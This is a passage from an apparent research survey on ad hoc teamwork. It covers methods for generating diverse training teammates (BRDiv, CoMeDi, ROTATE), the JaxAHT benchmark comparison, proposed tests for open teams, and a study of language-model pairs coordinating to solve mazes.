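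FCP finds unusual conventions only by luck. If one training run in a hundred leads to a certain convention, there is about a 72% chance that none of 32 runs will produce it.

### Looking for teammates that need different responses

Different behaviour does not always give the learner something new to learn. If two teammates take different routes to the same landmark, the learner can respond to both by going to that landmark. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. Their method, BRDiv, trains $K$ teammates together with a best response to each. Let $C_{jk}$ be the return when teammate $j$ plays with the best response to teammate $k$. BRDiv maximises an objective that simplifies to

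$$(2K-1)\sum_j C_{jj} \; - \; 2\sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}.$$

Each teammate should do well with its own best response and badly with the other teammates' best responses. In one test game, two agents on a 5 by 5 grid must meet in a corner. The reward is 1 in two of the corners and 0.75 in the other two. With four teammates and no discounting, BRDiv's objective is $7 \times 4 - 2 \times 4 = 20$ if two teammates go to each of the better corners, and $7 \times 3.5 = 24.5$ if each teammate goes to a different corner. The objective is therefore higher when the teammates cover all four corners, although two of them then get a lower reward. A learner trained with them has to learn to follow its teammate to any corner.

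In the experiments, learners trained with BRDiv's teammates did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal teammates than learners whose training teammates differed only in how they moved or acted. But a teammate can also make $C_{jk}$ low by ruining the game whenever it meets the wrong partner.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how this happens in Overcooked. A cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. Its training partner picks the plate up, and they cook normally. If no one picks it up, the cook sabotages the rest of the game. Two pairs that cook in much the same way then appear to have incompatible conventions.

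CoMeDi adds one convention at a time. Each new convention is trained to earn a high return when paired with itself and a low return when paired with the earlier convention most compatible with it. To discourage sabotage, CoMeDi also trains the players from situations reached partly through play with outsiders. The players switch, at a random moment and without notice, to playing with their own partner for the normal reward, so an untouched plate is no longer a reliable sign that cooperation will go unrewarded.

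In a user study, a learner trained with CoMeDi's conventions scored higher with people than learners trained by self-play or with statistically diverse teammates. But a search for incompatible conventions can still miss the ones that people use. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports that training with CoMeDi's teammates produced no strategies that used tomatoes, and that the learner cooperated poorly with people.

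### Generating teammates that expose the learner's weaknesses

FCP, BRDiv and CoMeDi finish making teammates before the learner starts to train. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, instead make each new teammate in response to the learner's current weaknesses. They measure these by regret, the return the learner misses by not playing the best response:

$$J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_{-e}), \pi_{-e}) - J(\pi_e, \pi_{-e})$$

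ROTATE alternates between training a new teammate with which the learner has high regret and training the learner with teammates drawn uniformly from all those generated so far. In the table above, learner A has a regret of 20 with the skilled teammate and 40 with the novice, so ROTATE would tend to generate more teammates like the novice for A. Learner B has a regret of 80 with the skilled teammate and 0 with the novice, so ROTATE would tend to generate more teammates like the skilled one for B.

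Maximising a learner's regret can also produce teammates that sabotage it. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot cook that works well until a partner comes too close, then stops for the rest of the episode. The best response to this cook is to keep a distance, which earns a high reward. A learner that comes too close earns no further reward, so its regret is high, but it can learn little once the kitchen is blocked.

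ROTATE discourages this by also measuring regret from situations that arise in play with the learner, and by rewarding the teammate for how well the best possible partner could do from there. A cook that has stopped gets a low reward, because nobody can finish a dish with it. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-step game with a sabotage action. Teammates generated by measuring regret only from the start of the game almost always chose sabotage in over a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

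Training with more cooperative teammates was not always better, though. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, learners generalised best when ROTATE put moderate weight on the teammates' competence, while in foraging a higher weight helped.

ROTATE had the highest mean normalised return in five of six foraging and Overcooked tasks, all except a kitchen where each cook has everything it needs to work alone. FCP was a strong competitor, especially with test teammates trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which resembled its training teammates.

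### The JaxAHT comparison

*JaxAHT*, whose corresponding author is also one of ROTATE's two lead researchers, reported a larger comparison in September 2026. It covered foraging on 7 by 7 and 12 by 12 grids, two Overcooked kitchens (Cramped Room and Coordination Ring), and Mini Hanabi, which has three colours and three ranks instead of five of each.

The researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method on each task, including all 90 possible combinations for FCP. They chose the best settings using teammates that appeared in neither training nor the final test, then ran each method with five random seeds.

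They also limited how much training each method received, so that no method could win simply by training for longer. Methods that generate teammates had 195 million steps in total, or 390 million in Coordination Ring, where learning is slower. For methods that make the teammates first, the total included 30 or 60 million steps for training the learner.

No method was best on every task. ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first in at least one task. FCP's good results surprised the researchers, because its supposed weaknesses had motivated many of the later methods. The researchers suggest that earlier studies may have controlled training budgets less carefully.

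The test teammates may also have favoured some methods. Besides hand-written programs and agents based on human play, they included agents trained with BRDiv, CoMeDi and the algorithm that FCP uses to train its population. Learners trained with these methods could therefore be tested with teammates much like their training partners, an advantage ROTATE did not have. *ICRL4AHT* largely avoids this overlap by testing mainly with hand-written teammates.

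### When did modelling teammates help?

In a separate comparison, three different learners trained with the same teammates, drawn from FCP and from CoMeDi. Two of the learners, LIAM and MeLIBA, learn explicit descriptions of teammates. The third was a recurrent learner with no teammate model.

In Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than both LIAM and the learner without a model, and LIAM beat that learner in Cramped Room. All three performed similarly in foraging. In Mini Hanabi, MeLIBA and LIAM both did much worse than the learner without a model.

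The researchers attribute this pattern to roles. In Overcooked, if one cook carries onions, the other should deliver dishes, so the best response depends heavily on what the teammate does. They suggest that these responses are hard to learn without an explicit description of the teammate. In the other games, the recurrent network may already retain enough information, and the extra training objective may interfere with earning reward.

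The explanation is plausible, but these games differ in many ways besides roles. In Hanabi, for example, players cannot see their own cards. The researchers also cite Mon-Williams and colleagues' finding that recurrent agents can model teammates without being told to. But that experiment used Overcooked, where *JaxAHT* found that explicit models help. In that experiment, the learner could assign jobs to its teammate, which may explain the difference.

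A better test would keep the kitchen the same and change only the teammates. *JaxAHT* already includes hand-written cooks that specialise in onions or plates, and others that do the whole job. If roles explain MeLIBA's advantage, that advantage should be large with specialists and small with cooks that all do the whole job. Researchers could also check whether a simple classifier can identify the teammate's role from each learner's memory. The classifier should do better with MeLIBA's memory than with the memory of the learner without a model, mainly in games with roles.

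It would also help to measure how much a learner gains from knowing its teammate's type. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) reports this for Overcooked with five known types of teammate. In Cramped Room, a learner that always used the same policy scored 45.6, while one told the type and given the matching best response scored 188. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks depend less on each other, the scores were 189.6 and 272. If the same comparison showed a large gap in Overcooked and a small one in foraging, it would support *JaxAHT*'s explanation.

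### When the estimated best response is not the best

*JaxAHT* estimates best-response returns by training a separate learner with each test teammate, testing each learner with every teammate, and keeping the highest return for each teammate. For some foraging teammates, it uses a programmed optimal partner instead.

Even so, learners trained with many teammates sometimes beat these estimates. The researchers suggest that practice with varied partners taught the learners skills that are hard to learn from a single difficult teammate. Training time may also have contributed, since each supposed best response trained for 10 million steps while the learners trained for at least 30 million, though they divided that time among many teammates.

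An estimate that is too low makes the normalised return too high. If the novice's best response in the earlier example were estimated at 20 instead of 40, learner B would score 2 with the novice. The researchers raised the estimates whenever a learner beat them, so no average return could exceed its estimate. But the true best response may still be better than any they found. Adding a stronger method to the comparison could therefore lower every other method's score. It could even change their order, because the estimates would rise for some teammates and not for others.

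Poor estimates can also affect training. If ROTATE underestimates how well the best response to a new teammate performs, the learner's regret looks too small, and the method may skip a teammate that could have helped the learner improve. Wang and colleagues found some errors in ROTATE's estimates but no consistent bias. They train each best response alongside its teammate, including from situations that arise in play with the learner, so their result does not contradict *JaxAHT*'s.

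### What a test of open teams should vary

*JaxAHT* fixes the number of agents, so its rankings are weak evidence of how well a method copes when teammates enter or leave. A learner can do well in these tests by identifying its teammate once and never checking again. FCP, BRDiv, CoMeDi and ROTATE could all supply teammates for open teams, but researchers would still have to decide when those teammates enter and leave.

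A useful test would change one feature of the team at a time, starting from a closed team of familiar types. The numbers in this table are only examples.

| Test | Team size | Types | Changes during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | Familiar | None |
| Larger team | 5 | Familiar | None |
| New types | 3 | Unfamiliar | None |
| Replacement, same type | 3 | Familiar | A teammate gives way to another of the same type |
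| Replacement, new type | 3 | Familiar | A teammate gives way to another of a different type |
| Departure | 3, then 2 | Familiar | A teammate leaves halfway |
| Arrival | 2, then 3 | Familiar | A teammate arrives halfway |

Replacing a teammate with another of the same type may interrupt what the team was doing, but the learner can keep its belief about the type. If the learner does much worse when the newcomer is of a different type, it is probably slow to revise that belief.

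Arrivals and departures also change the team's size, so testing their effect requires closed teams of both sizes for comparison. Suppose a closed team of three earns a reward of 6 per episode and a closed team of two earns 4, both at a steady rate. If one of three members leaves halfway through an episode, and this has no effect beyond making the team smaller, the team should earn about 5. If it earns 4.2, the disruption from the departure has reduced its reward by about 0.8.

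Separate tests could vary when the team changes, how often it changes, and whether the intervals are regular or random. Some tests should use a schedule that the learner did not see in training, because it may have memorised when teammates leave. Others should hide the change to find out whether the learner can detect it.

Each timetable also needs its own estimate of the best possible return. The partner used for that estimate could know the types of everyone present but should not know who will arrive later. Otherwise the learner would lose points for not foreseeing arrivals that nobody could predict.

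### Language models with unfamiliar partners

The robots in the RoboCup drop-in games could exchange only fixed-format messages, but language models can discuss a plan after they meet. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 models could do this, using mazes on a 6 by 6 grid.

Two agents each received a map of a maze with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and had up to 50 messages to reach the goal. They could write in any format, so they first had to agree on how to describe positions. In one failed attempt, one agent gave the row before the column, but its partner read the first number as the column.

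Another language model extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checked it against the maze. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents' last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, their score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step maze scores 0.75. For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps. Each model ran 100 trials alone and with a copy of itself, and each pair of different models ran at least 50.

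Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Copies have the same training, so the drop came from the difficulty of sharing information and agreeing on moves, not from having an unfamiliar partner. Pairs of different models are closer to ad hoc teamwork, and their results depended on which model spoke first. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models, the stronger o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

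| First speaker | Second speaker | Mean score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

When o3 spoke first, it explained its coordinate system, gave the starting position and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, it was less clear, and o3 partly copied its style and planned only a few moves ahead. The score can also overstate a pair's success. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39 but solved almost no mazes.

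A model's ranking depended on its partner here too. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself, below GPT-4.1's 0.55. When the partner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, speaking first, Claude scored 0.86 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.68. Claude's score with its copy was low partly because the copies sometimes explored separately and the grader could not follow them.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. Even then, the gap was not universal, as GPT-5 scored 0.99 with a copy of itself and did almost as well on 10 by 10 mazes.

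The experiments test whether an agent can establish a shared way of communicating with a partner it does not control but shares a goal with. They involve only two agents and do not test whether an agent can work out a silent teammate's habits from its actions.

In one experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced a partner partway through, swapping o3 for a weaker model or a weaker model for o3 after two to eight messages. A single opening message from o3 helped weaker models considerably, even though o3 had seen only half the maze. Bringing in o3 helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking. This experiment comes closest to an open team, but the incoming model could read the whole conversation so far, while a robot that joins a team in the middle of a task may have no such record.
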